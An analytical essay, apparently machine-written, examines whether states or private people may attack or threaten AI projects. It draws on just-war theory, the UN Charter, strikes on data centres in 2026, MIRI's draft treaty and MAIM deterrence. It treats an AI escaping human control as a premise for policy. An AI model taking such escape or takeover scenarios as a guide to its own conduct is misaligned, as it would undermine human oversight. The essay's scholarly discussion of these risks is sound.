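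Extinction is so large a loss that even a small chance of it can outweigh everything else in the calculation. If every life counts equally, a war that was certain to kill a million people but would remove the danger completely would be proportionate if the chance of extinction were above one in 8,000. Counting 10 trillion people who might live in the future would lower that threshold to about one in 10 million. Almost any powerful technology might carry a risk that small, so the argument seems to permit almost any war.

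Yudkowsky named a version of this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. A stranger asks for your wallet and threatens to use magic powers to kill an astronomical number of people if you refuse. You don't believe him, but if he names a large enough number, even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth seems to make it worth paying. This reasoning is a problem for someone who thinks the danger from AI is remote but would bomb anyway. Yudkowsky's own case for airstrikes doesn't rely on it, because he doesn't consider the danger remote.

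Part of the problem comes from counting the risk of extinction from the AI project but not from the war. Suppose the war in the first example had a one-in-a-hundred chance of ending humanity, perhaps through famine and collapse. The strike would then add a 0.01 per cent chance of extinction. It would reduce the overall risk only if the project had more than a 0.04 per cent chance of causing extinction. Counting more future people doesn't lower this threshold, because they would be lost whether the war or the project caused extinction. The threshold is still low, but it is thousands of times higher than one in 10 million.

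Some philosophers would also limit how far small benefits to many people can add up to outweigh a large harm to a few, and Frick's method of comparing complaints one person at a time has this effect. At the break-even risk of 0.35 per cent, the strike lowers each person's risk from AI by about 0.09 percentage points but raises the risk from war by 0.9 points for someone in the endangered city. Her complaint is far stronger than anyone else's, even though total benefit and total harm are equal. At a 2 per cent risk the comparison is much closer, since a farmer on a remote island gains 0.5 points and she loses 0.4 on balance. This reply therefore rules out wars over unlikely dangers, but not every war to prevent extinction. Its critics will say that if enough people each gain a little safety, some of them will survive because of it.

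Another reply is to discount speculative risks, as McMahan requires when a government kills people who are not liable. A government could treat every risk below some cut-off as zero, but any cut-off is arbitrary, and a careless government could ignore a serious danger by dividing it into small risks. It seems better to discount risks for weak evidence than for being small. Astronomers can use an asteroid's orbit to calculate that it has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the Earth. A one-in-a-million chance that a particular AI project will end the world usually just means "very unlikely", and the true figure could be a thousand times higher or lower. Weak evidence may be enough to justify paying for safety research, which kills nobody, but a war needs much better evidence.

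The rival can make the same calculation. If two countries each have a project with a 2 per cent risk, and each thinks the other's is the dangerous one, the calculation favours a strike by both. Each strike carries a risk of war, and the mutual fear that Shue describes gives both a motive to go first. McMahan notes that soldiers fighting for an unjust cause mostly believe it is just, so they would weigh the harm they do against imaginary benefits. Governments that are wrong about the danger could make the same mistake with low break-even figures.

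There is an older argument about whether a sufficiently terrible danger removes the protection of civilians altogether. Walzer thinks it can, in what he calls a supreme emergency, and his main example is Britain's bombing of German cities while a Nazi victory still seemed close. Alex Bellamy, in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non combatants in war*, argues that even a supreme emergency can't justify attacking civilians, partly because sound strategy directs force against the enemy's military, so military necessity can't require such attacks. According to Bellamy, the philosopher Brian Orend considers an absolute ban unrealistic and unreasonable, since it means doing justice whatever the consequences.

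Orend's complaint has some force when human extinction is at stake. But even if Walzer is right to allow the exception, it applies only when the danger is close as well as terrible, and a training run with an uncertain result a year away would not qualify. The exception matters most for plans to kill researchers deliberately. A strike aimed at machines doesn't need it, although the strike may still kill too many people as a side effect.

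### What happened to Amazon's data centres

The million lives a year in the example represent the benefit of future medicines, but data centres also run services that people use now. Iran's attack on Amazon's sites in the Gulf is the best-documented case of what happens when those services fail. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone came down near a third site in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from firefighting.

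Two days later, *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) described the disruption as localised. Amazon groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three separate availability zones, so that other sites can take over when one fails. But the system couldn't cope with losing several sites. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and *AWS UAE Data Center Hit Amid Iran-Israel War, Regional Services Disrupted* (Outlook Business) names Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank among those affected. At the end of April, Amazon's status page still listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted, according to *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

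In Bahrain, damage to a second zone in April took the whole region offline. On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). Most customers had moved elsewhere by then, often by restoring backups. The lasting harm therefore fell mainly on customers with no copy elsewhere, who were probably not the ones Iran most wanted to hurt.

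*Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (EnterpriseAM, 2026) reports that Amazon had still not restored its Bahrain region by late October. It also reports that the speaker of Iran's parliament was by then threatening governments and companies that supported AI firms he accused of helping Iran's enemies.

Other countries' data centres have come under attack too. On 11 March a strike hit one in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held pay records for the army and the Revolutionary Guard. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the strike delayed military pay and shut down the bank's online services, at least for a time. In October, Ukrainian drones reportedly struck three data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex, interrupting email, payments and navigation. According to Mint's *Decoded*,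 those sites housed three supercomputers with advanced Nvidia chips, but it isn't clear how much the attack will slow Russian AI.

These attacks were made in wartime and for other reasons, but they are useful evidence of what a planner should expect a strike to break. A site used only to train one model might serve few outsiders, while a large commercial site could also be hosting a hospital's records.

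### When a data centre is a military objective

The law of armed conflict governs how states fight, regardless of who started the war or why. It would also apply to a strike in peacetime. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt point out in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* that Iran's bombardment itself began an armed conflict with the Emirates and Bahrain, so these rules applied to the drone attacks.

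An attacker may aim only at military objectives. To qualify, an object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, use or intended future use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A data centre that is processing an army's intelligence or running its targeting software would normally qualify, but one that holds the personnel files of park rangers would not, even if the rangers work for a branch of the army.

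AI training is harder to classify. Reporters have said that the United States used Anthropic's model Claude in its strikes on Iran, and Anthropic built Claude partly with chips in an Amazon data centre in Indiana. The Intercept asked the legal scholar Ioannis Kalpouzos whether that made the Indiana site the equivalent of a bomb factory. He answered that it depends on what the site is doing when it is attacked. It might be a lawful target if it is improving a model that soldiers are using, but having trained the model in the past is not enough. Klonowska and Schmitt agree that past training is not enough.

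A state that attacked a data centre to stop superintelligence would usually have to justify the target by its intended future use. In Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, Schmitt writes that this requires reliable evidence that the enemy will use the object for military purposes. Worst-case assumptions and the mere possibility of conversion aren't enough. So a data centre wouldn't become a lawful target just because a rival could one day turn its general-purpose model into a weapon, but it might if the rival had ordered that the finished model be assigned to a missile command.

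Loss of control fits the definition even less well. If the fear is that a civilian company's system will escape, the project contributes to nobody's military action, so bombing it would be an attack on a civilian object. Loss of control is therefore one of the weakest legal grounds for an attack, though it gives the attacker its best moral argument from necessity. Changing the law to add an exception would carry the same dangers as any general permission for preventive force, even if the law's drafters weren't thinking of machines that could kill everyone by accident.

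The United States treats some things that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil for export, as military objectives. Schmitt and most states and commentators reject this view because nearly all productive work in a country at war helps pay for the war. American officials have their own reason to be cautious about extending the view to AI, because if a Chinese cloud company's profits made its data centres lawful targets in a war, China could say the same about Amazon's.

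Under the prevailing rule, a commander who is in doubt about whether an object is civilian must treat it as civilian. Iranian state television said that Iran had attacked the Amazon sites to identify their role in supporting the enemy's military, but an attacker has to establish that role before it fires. Klonowska and Schmitt found no public evidence that any army was using the sites, and said that without such use the strikes were unlawful. They did not reach a final verdict because the facts weren't public. Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, called the strikes likely war crimes.

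If an army and a hospital share a data centre, the dominant view is that the whole building becomes a military objective. The United States and Israel leave out the hospital's servers when they judge whether the damage is excessive, but the International Committee of the Red Cross would count them, at least where the attacker can tell that they are purely civilian. An attacker might also have to use a cyber operation instead of a bomb if that would cut off the army and spare the patients.

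Either way, an attacker must count foreseeable deaths and injuries outside the building. If losing the servers would stop a hospital from treating patients, the resulting deaths count, but the inconvenience of being unable to open a banking app doesn't. Moffet and Travers worry most about software that manages water, electricity and transport, because its failure could endanger people who have never heard of the data centre. Attackers may find such effects hard to foresee, since cloud companies seldom reveal what a given building runs. A government that strikes without knowing this risks those people's lives, and it can't assume that the unknown harm is zero.

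Governments can make this less likely by keeping military work out of buildings that serve civilians. The law already requires them to do this where feasible, and Moffet and Travers compare sharing a data centre to putting a munitions factory in a residential area. Physical separation alone may not be enough. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, warns that an army's cloud services may run partly in neutral countries, so an enemy trying to shut them down could be drawn into attacking those countries.

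The staff keep their protection as civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting. UNIDIR asks whether running a shared data centre could count as direct participation, but doesn't answer the question. A technician who keeps a targeting system working during a battle might lose her protection. A cleaner certainly wouldn't, and on any ordinary reading a researcher training a model in peacetime wouldn't either. The deaths of protected staff count in the proportionality assessment even under the American view, which excludes the civilian servers beside them.

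A strike could pass the legal test and still be morally disproportionate. The law weighs civilian harm against military advantage, which an aggressor can gain as easily as its victim. McMahan objects that military advantage has no value in itself and can offset the death of an innocent person only if it serves an end that is good for everyone concerned. A state that bombed a military data centre to protect its own monopoly on AI might gain a large and definite military advantage, but this could not justify killing a cleaner who worked there.

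## Who may decide to use force

Legitimate authority is a separate test from necessity and proportionality. A government may be right that a strike on an AI project is necessary and proportionate and still not be entitled to order it, just as a surgeon may be right that a patient needs an operation but can't perform it if he refuses. People who have warned about superintelligence for years can easily confuse being right about the danger with being entitled to use force, because each sign that they were right feels like permission to act.

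Older just-war writers mainly wanted to stop private lords from starting wars, so they accepted any sovereign ruler's authority to start one. A ruler could claim to act for the people who would fight and pay, but not for a nurse in a third country who might die in the retaliation. She can't vote the attacking government out, and none of its ministers is responsible for representing her. Before a government puts her at risk of nuclear war, her own government should have some say, or at least someone other than the attacker should check the evidence.

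The victim of an attack already under way doesn't have to consult anyone first. A state considering preventive force usually has time to consult others, which makes acting alone harder to excuse. In its 2002 strategy, the Bush administration said it would act alone if necessary, but only in a just cause, and it meant to judge the cause itself. Lango questions whether a state that acts preventively on its own can satisfy just-war principles.

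### The UN Charter and the veto

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's territory or political independence. Article 51 makes an exception for self-defence if an armed attack occurs, until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Article 39 lets the Council decide whether something is a threat to the peace, and Article 42 lets it authorise military action if it thinks sanctions and other peaceful measures would be inadequate. Article 39 doesn't require the threat to be imminent, so the Council could lawfully authorise an attack on an AI project that was still a year from completion.

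After the invasion of Iraq, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked a panel chaired by Anand Panyarachun, a former prime minister of Thailand, whether these rules still worked. In 2004 the panel accepted that a state may use force without the Security Council's approval against an imminent attack if nothing else would stop it and the response is proportionate. It said a state that fears a more distant danger should take its evidence to the Council. If the Council refuses, the panel argued, there is by definition time to try persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment, and then to ask again. The panel warned that if one state may use preventive force unilaterally, "allowing one to so act is to allow all," and it opposed any rewriting of Article 51.

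The argument about time is weaker for AI than for most weapons. A danger may be a year away while the last good chance to prevent it is this week, for example because the developer is about to copy a finished model to other sites. The panel's warning about what other states would then do doesn't depend on how much time there is.

In June 1981 the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously for Resolution 487, which condemned Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a clear violation of the Charter. The resolution recognised Iraq's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, said that Iraq was entitled to redress, and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to international inspection. A state that bombed a rival's data centre while running a similar project at home could expect the same call for inspection. But the Council imposed no sanctions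 on Israel, so the resolution is much better evidence of what the law forbids than of what happens to states that break it.

A UN Security Council resolution authorising force needs nine of the fifteen votes and fails if any of the five permanent members votes against it. A member involved in a dispute must abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on force. China and the United States could therefore each veto an attack on their own data centres. Because they have the leading projects, the Council can't authorise force against the projects that other governments are most likely to fear.

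One can see the Security Council veto as a defect or a safety device. The political scientist Inis Claude compared it to "a fuse in an electrical circuit", because it disables the Council when the great powers are in sharp conflict. A resolution to bomb a nuclear power might lead to the kind of war that the Council exists to prevent, so a veto seems useful in that case. But the veto has also blocked action for worse reasons. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the Council's approval, and an independent commission later judged the campaign illegal but legitimate. That judgement gives little support for bombing an AI project, since the abuses in Kosovo were already happening when NATO acted.

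### Approval beforehand and review afterwards

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane wanted a better procedure for deciding on preventive force. According to Banta's *Grasping neither war nor peace* (2020), they consider the present rules too restrictive, because a veto in the UN Security Council can block a justified attack, and too permissive, because nobody holds governments to account for attacks the Council approves.

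In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), Buchanan and Keohane propose that a state wanting to attack should first make a contract with a diverse group of other states. It would then present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to let an impartial body evaluate the attack afterwards. That body would check whether the attacker's claims had been accurate and whether it had used proportionate force, as well as the claims of the states that had opposed the attack.

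Both the attacker and the states that opposed the attack could face penalties. An attacker whose case proved false might owe compensation, and it could deposit the money beforehand so that it couldn't refuse to pay. The United States and Iran used a similar arrangement in 1981 to settle claims after the hostage crisis. If the attack proved justified, its opponents might have to help pay for reconstruction. If the Council blocked the attack, the state that proposed it could present its case to a coalition of democratic states, which would have its own procedures for approval and review.

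A permanent member could defeat this scheme by vetoing the findings against itself. Buchanan and Keohane suggest the Council could agree in advance to treat votes on the review as procedural, because the veto doesn't apply to procedural votes.

Some critics doubt that anything short of a world government could make a great power accept a penalty. Buchanan answers that powerful states have a reason to accept one because they want allies and credibility. The costs of two wars give some support to this. Other countries paid about 80 per cent of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the UN Security Council had approved, but the United States was paying over 80 per cent of the cost of the 2003 invasion, which the Council had not approved. Still, a government that believes its survival is at stake will probably attack even if it has to pay the whole cost itself.

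A fair procedure also can't replace the other tests. In *Justifying Preventive Force* (2005), a reply to the philosopher Steven Lee, Buchanan and Keohane say they aimed to show that preventive force could be justified if states decided on it through an appropriate institutional process. Such a process may make errors less likely, but it can't make a data centre's engineers liable to be killed. Banta argues that the scheme also does too little about the harm that follows a war. He imagines the 2003 invasion of Iraq under its rules and concludes that the harm afterwards would probably still have been disproportionate. A raid without an occupation would do less of such harm, though the people attacked would still have good reason to resent it.

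### Reviewing a strike on an AI project

Suppose the United States wants to bomb an AI project in a country without a veto. It tells the Security Council that the site contains 300,000 advanced chips, that the developer has cancelled its safety tests, and that the finished system would probably escape human control. After the attack, reviewers could count the wrecked chips and ask the engineers about the tests. But they couldn't find out whether the system would have escaped, because the attack ended the training run. In Iraq, inspectors could search for the alleged weapons, and finding none was evidence against the claim.

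The scheme could therefore punish lies about hardware, tests or military plans, but rarely a bad forecast. It would still be useful if the Council insisted that the case for an attack rest mainly on claims reviewers could check. A government that had to deposit billions of dollars before making those claims might examine its intelligence more carefully.

The penalties for wrongly opposing an attack would be harder to apply, because if the opponents blocked it and the AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to penalise them. Buchanan and Keohane also designed their scheme for dangers where someone plans a wrongful act that would suddenly cause massive human rights violations. That includes a plan to subjugate other countries with superintelligence but not an accident that the developers were trying to avoid, so a government that feared loss of control would need a different rule.

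If the project were in China, the United States would have to use the fallback coalition. China would have no vote in it and would probably regard it as a hostile alliance. Partly for this reason, Buchanan and Keohane later doubted that a coalition of democracies should authorise humanitarian interventions. The fallback is also one-sided, because China has no coalition of democracies to ask for permission, even though it has more reason than the United States to fear a rival's monopoly while American companies lead.

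### Enforcing an agreement that the target has signed

An attacker has a better claim to authority if the target agreed to a limit, agreed that others could enforce it, and then broke it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a detailed proposal for such an agreement in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for the United States and China to lead a worldwide ban on training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetical operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed.

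Under Article XII of the draft agreement, a member state could take "Protective Actions" if it had credible evidence that another state was breaking the limits in pursuit of superintelligence. These actions range from cyber sabotage to military attacks on hardware. Except in emergencies, the member would first have to try other approaches, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, could not aim at conquest or regime change, and would have to stop once the danger had ended. The acting state would publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

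These restrictions are valuable, but the draft lets a single member decide to attack without anyone's prior approval. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would review the attack afterwards. It would decide by consensus, so on a plain reading either country could block a finding against itself. Buchanan and Keohane's idea of a review without a veto would be a considerable improvement.

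The draft also presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Enforcers would not have to prove intent, but the presumption would also cover a company that slightly exceeded the limit while training a translation system. As some protection against such errors, an accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, and inspectors could demand access to a site within 24 hours. An enforcer that skipped those steps without a real emergency would have a much weaker claim to be enforcing the agreement.

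The target's signature matters more if its government gave it freely. Scher and colleagues would deny unsupervised AI chips to states that refused to join, and they suggest economic sanctions where milder incentives fail. A small country that signed under such pressure consented less fully than one that could have refused without serious harm to itself. After signing, it could also be bound by amendments that only the United States and China had approved. It could leave after a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters first, and Article XV would still allow force against it if it later pursued superintelligence. The members would then be relying on the danger to justify force, because the state would have withdrawn its consent.

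### States that never signed

The draft allows the same force against states that never joined. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. They say self-defence may require "pre-emptive actions" because superintelligence would threaten everyone. But Article 51 applies to armed attacks, and a training run is not one. States also can't widen Article 51 by signing a treaty among themselves, because the Charter prevails over conflicting treaties and a treaty does not normally bind a state that hasn't joined it.

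Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the 2025 attacks on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as precedents. These examples show that states sometimes use force to stop weapons programmes, but as Resolution 487 made clear, doing so can still be illegal. Scher and colleagues also cite North Korea, which left a treaty but still faced Security Council sanctions after its 2006 nuclear test. That is a precedent for acting through the Council without an attack.

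In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky says that when he wrote "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" in 2023, he meant force by states to protect a ban already in place. He sees no reason to use nuclear weapons for this. In his view, lawful force differs from ordinary violence because people can learn the rules and stay safe by obeying them. He wants the force behind an AI ban to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", and he wants the great powers to make their intentions plain to states that have not signed.

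A clear warning would make a war by misunderstanding less likely and give the target a chance to comply, but it doesn't give the state issuing it any authority. A gangster can also announce his prices in advance and leave everyone who pays alone. Yudkowsky notes that predictable laws can be very unjust, such as one that makes a peasant hand over two-thirds of his harvest. To justify binding outsiders, he needs his other argument, that a superintelligence built in one country could kill people in every other. That is a strong reason to want a rule that covers everyone, but it doesn't settle who may make or enforce it.

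Security Council approval is a better basis for using force than either Article 51 or a warning. Nearly every state has joined the United Nations and so has accepted the Council's power to act against threats to the peace. At present the veto makes this power useless against the leading AI projects. If the United States and China had both signed a ban, however, most of the remaining targets would be countries without a veto. Britain, France or Russia could still block a resolution, but a coalition that had persuaded the United States and China to stop would have a fair chance of persuading them too. Scher and colleagues list an appeal to the Council as one option among several. Their scheme would have a much better claim to authority if it required the Council's approval before an attack on an outsider, except in a real emergency.

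### Enforcement against a nuclear power

Yudkowsky's hardest example is North Korea, which he says may have about 50 nuclear bombs. He imagines it stealing chips and building a data centre that nobody can monitor. He would have the United States and China threaten to destroy the site with conventional weapons unless North Korea closed it, and carry out the threat if diplomacy failed. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, since its leaders know how that would end. He also doesn't think that fear of a nuclear attack should stop other states from protecting all life on Earth.

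Such a strike would still impose risk, even if every step was lawful. Many of the people most exposed to North Korean retaliation live in Seoul, and some would face a greater chance of dying because of a decision made in Washington or Beijing. The members' promise not to retaliate wouldn't protect them, because North Korea would have made no such promise. If South Korea had joined the agreement and voted for the strike, its people would have accepted the risk in the limited sense that citizens accept what their government does. Under the MIRI draft, South Korea could join but would at first have no seat on the Executive Council. North Korean civilians would have had no say at all.

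Attacking another country's data centre puts people at risk, which might be justified if the data centre was dangerous enough. But a government that calls the attack "enforcement" should still have to estimate how many people it endangers, because the label doesn't reduce that number. At the very least, the governments whose cities are within range should have a vote on whether to attack.

### Private persons and companies

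Private people sometimes have the right to use force. Anyone may grab the arm of a gunman who is about to shoot, because there is no time to call the police. But someone who fears a company that hopes to finish a powerful model next year has plenty of time to go to legislators, regulators, courts and the press.

Someone who sets fire to an AI laboratory to save humanity has no mandate to act on humanity's behalf. Nobody chose the arsonist or checked their evidence, and nobody can hold them to terms for ending the attacks. The arsonist may be right about superintelligence, but so may thousands of other people, each with a different idea of whom to attack. AI researchers would have to fear all of them if being right were enough to justify an attack.

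After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Yudkowsky condemned such attacks and wrote that Altman should fear no force except that of the law. His main argument is that private violence can't work. If an attack ruined one company, others would buy the chips, and if one researcher died, someone else would make a different advance a few months later. He argues that only a worldwide ban could stop superintelligence. He adds that violence costs a movement public sympathy, and that its leaders are begging their supporters to stay peaceful. A commenter on the essay said they had heard that two activist groups, Stop AI and PauseAI, had explicitly rejected the attacker's open interest in violence.

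Violence probably doesn't work, but that is an incomplete reason to reject it, because it would no longer hold if someone found an attack that did work. Some commenters have already challenged part of this argument by pointing out that successful movements tend to hide their violent episodes. A firmer objection is that the attackers lack the authority to decide to use force, which is true even if their attack would succeed.

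One commenter objected that states don't have a monopoly on legitimate force, since Parliament was defending established rights when it fought Charles I. That may be so, but Parliament could claim to represent much of the country, and it could debate its decisions and negotiate a peace. A lone attacker or a small, self-appointed group can do none of these things.

Companies have no better claim than campaigners to decide to use force, and they also have a financial motive. Suppose engineers at an American laboratory hacked a Chinese competitor because they sincerely believed its model was about to escape. Chinese officials might be unable to tell the attack from a US government operation, and might retaliate against the United States. The engineers would have imposed a risk of war on millions of people who had never heard of them. They could have given their evidence to their own government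 and to the Chinese developer, and if they thought their own company's model was just as dangerous, they could have refused to work on it.

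## Threatening sabotage instead of carrying it out

A government that fears a rival's AI project may threaten to attack it, hoping that the rival will stop and no attack will be needed. This is deterrence, the attempt to prevent an act by making someone expect that it will fail or do them more harm than good. If the threat works, it avoids the deaths and damage an attack could cause, but the threat itself may still harm people.

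### What an unused threat imposes

Paul Ramsey, an American theologian, imagined a holiday weekend on which nobody died on the roads because someone had tied a baby to the front bumper of every car. The drivers took great care, and no baby came to harm. Ramsey used the example to criticise nuclear deterrence, which also protects people by endangering innocents. Walzer replied in *Just and Unjust Wars* that the babies are captives, whereas people who live under a nuclear threat go to work and bring up their children much as they would have anyway.

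That is a real difference, but tying the babies there was wrong partly because careful drivers still crash sometimes. A threat against an AI project can likewise make the nurse in the country between two great powers more likely to die, even if her daily life stays the same. The government that made the threat might carry it out, perhaps after misreading harmless activity. Even if it is bluffing, the frightened rival might attack first.

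A successful threat also does harm, because patients lose the medicines the rival's abandoned project would have produced. They would lose the same medicines after a bombing, but a threat leaves them better off in one respect, since the machines survive and other medical researchers can use them.

### A small chance of war, many times over

Schelling asked how a state could credibly threaten a war that would ruin it too. In the essay "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", he answered that it can threaten to make war more likely rather than to start one. If a man in a rowing boat tells his companion he will tip it over and drown them both unless she rows, she won't believe him. If he starts rocking the boat, so that it might tip over, she has a reason to row. A state creates this kind of risk when it moves bombers closer to a rival, or damages one of the rival's computer clusters and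 hints at more. A misread signal or a panicking commander could then start a war even if the state doesn't want one.

A threat like rocking a boat works only because it is dangerous. As soon as the rocking starts, it puts everyone aboard at risk, including passengers who have no part in the quarrel.

Suppose each crisis over an AI project carries a 1 per cent chance of war. If the crises are independent, the chance of avoiding war in ten of them is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, which leaves about a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one war. The table shows how quickly the risk grows under other assumptions.

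| Chance of war per crisis | After 10 crises | After 50 crises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% |

If such a war would kill 500 million people, as in the earlier strike example, ten crises, each with a 1 per cent chance of starting it, would cause about 48 million expected deaths, more than the 40 million the strike was supposed to prevent. A policy of threats could therefore do more harm than the single attack it was meant to replace.

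Frick asks whether each stage of a policy is justifiable when it arrives. A government that relies on threats also needs to judge all the stages together, because it could find each of the ten crises acceptable and still have chosen a policy with nearly a one-in-ten chance of war. But an AI race might produce some of those crises without any threats, so only the risk that the threats add counts against them.

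In reality, one crisis can change the risk of the next. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications line, which probably made later crises safer. But a leader who has backed down once may feel unable to do it again, which makes the next crisis more dangerous. The 1 per cent figure is also invented, and nobody knows the true figure even for Cuba. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war in that crisis at between one in three and even.

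### Intending what it would be wrong to do

Some philosophers object to deterrence even when the risk is tiny, because of what the threatener intends. Gregory Kavka examined this objection in "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence" (1978). Suppose that an enemy will destroy your cities unless you sincerely intend to retaliate by destroying its cities, and that this intention will very probably deter it. If deterrence failed, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and save nobody, so it would be wrong. But forming the intention will probably save millions of lives. Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to act on.

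This conflicts with the Wrongful Intentions Principle, which holds that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. The principle is plausible in ordinary life. A man who resolves to poison his aunt if she leaves him out of her will is already at fault, even if it turns out that she included him. Kavka replies that an ordinary intention matters mainly because it makes the act more likely, whereas a deterrent intention also affects the enemy and is meant to prevent the situation in which it would be carried out.

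A good and rational leader may also be unable to sincerely intend to retaliate, because she knows that if deterrence fails she will have conclusive reason not to. She might have to corrupt herself or hand the decision to someone with fewer scruples. She could bluff instead, but the officers who would fire the missiles would have to believe the threat was real, so the policy would still depend on their willingness to kill millions.

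McMahan argued in "Deterrence and Deontology" (1985) that the principle can't support an absolute ban on deterrence. If the principle were absolute, it would forbid a government to make a threat that it was almost certain never to carry out, even if its enemy would otherwise very probably commit a massacre. It seems more plausible that a wrongful intention counts against a policy but that something important enough can outweigh it. In that case, how likely the government is to act on its intention matters a great deal, and so does what the threat prevents.

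International law is closer to the strict principle. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that if a particular use of force would be illegal, threatening it is illegal too. So if a state cannot legally bomb a data centre in peacetime, it cannot legally threaten to bomb it either.

### When the target is a machine

Destroying a city is almost always wrong, but disabling an unoccupied data centre might sometimes be permissible. If it is, intending to do it is not wrong either. Whether the threat is permissible then depends largely on the conditions attached to it. A threat to disable machines that a rival is about to use in an unjust attack covers only cases where the rival has given just cause, but a threat against any project that "might lead to superintelligence" covers many cases where the sabotage would fail the just-war tests.

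Kavka's paradox is also weaker for threats of sabotage. Sabotage can still delay a project after the threat has failed to stop it, whereas retaliating after a nuclear attack may protect nobody. An official with ordinary moral standards could therefore sincerely intend to carry out the threat, so the rival has more reason to believe her.

A government is more likely to carry out a threat of sabotage than a threat to destroy cities, so the milder threat can carry a greater risk of nuclear war. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a government carries out a threat to destroy cities with nuclear weapons, and a one-in-ten chance that it carries out a threat to disable machines. If one in 20 attacks on machines leads to nuclear war, then on these invented figures the milder threat carries five times the risk of nuclear war.

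A government that threatens to sabotage machines might end up threatening people too. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), in which David Abecassis gives his own views rather than MIRI's, distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes the target expect to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes it expect to be worse off even if it succeeds. Abecassis argues that sabotage would probably only slow a project. A state that hoped to dominate the world might accept a delay, so deterring it might require threats to attack things unrelated to AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* includes such attacks at the top of its escalation ladder. A government that relied on these threats would again be threatening people who had nothing to do with the project, so the objections to threatening cities would apply here too.

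### The case for MAIM

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that states are already approaching a standoff, because they are able to sabotage each other's projects and their fear of dominance and of loss of control gives them a motive. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to be put underground easily, and that security at most laboratories is remarkably lax. A powerful state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses only by spending time and money that it needs for the race. Intelligence agencies and military hackers would need little persuading, because their job is already to spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology.

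MAIM is supposed to prevent a race because a state that expects sabotage has less reason to bid for dominance. It is also supposed to prevent unnecessary attacks by replacing guesswork with warnings. States would discuss which projects they consider intolerable, let each other see enough to tell those projects from ordinary ones, and begin with mild measures that leave the target time to back down. They would also avoid fortifying their projects, because a rival that can still disable a project easily has less reason to start a war over it. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that Russia, for example, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing other countries' best models.

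IAPS notes that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race might advise American companies against adopting the strongest cybersecurity, so that China could monitor their work and sabotage it with hackers instead of missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the standoff would last only some years, until states could rely more on inspections. They think the threat of sabotage would help bring about that shift, since a wary government won't accept a limit that nobody can enforce.

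Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present MAIM as a description of how states will behave, and they advise states on keeping the standoff stable, not on launching attacks. Critics who say the three want to bomb data centres are therefore wrong. But their advice isn't neutral. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion article for general readers, predicts that MAIM will become the default and also lists things that the United States "must make clear" to its rivals. A state can't make a credible threat without preparing to carry it out, so anyone who recommends the threat has to justify the risks of that preparation.

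The standoff over threatened sabotage may not exist yet. The MIRI essay asks why, apart from export controls, states aren't already threatening or sabotaging AI projects to stop their progress. In an IAPS analysis, Oscar Delaney estimates in three steps how likely China is to attack American AI and the United States to back down. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance of all three. There is also about a 17 per cent chance, on the same figures, that China attacks and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4).

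### No clear line, and no clear view of it

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state could approach superintelligence through many small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND had already made a similar objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025).

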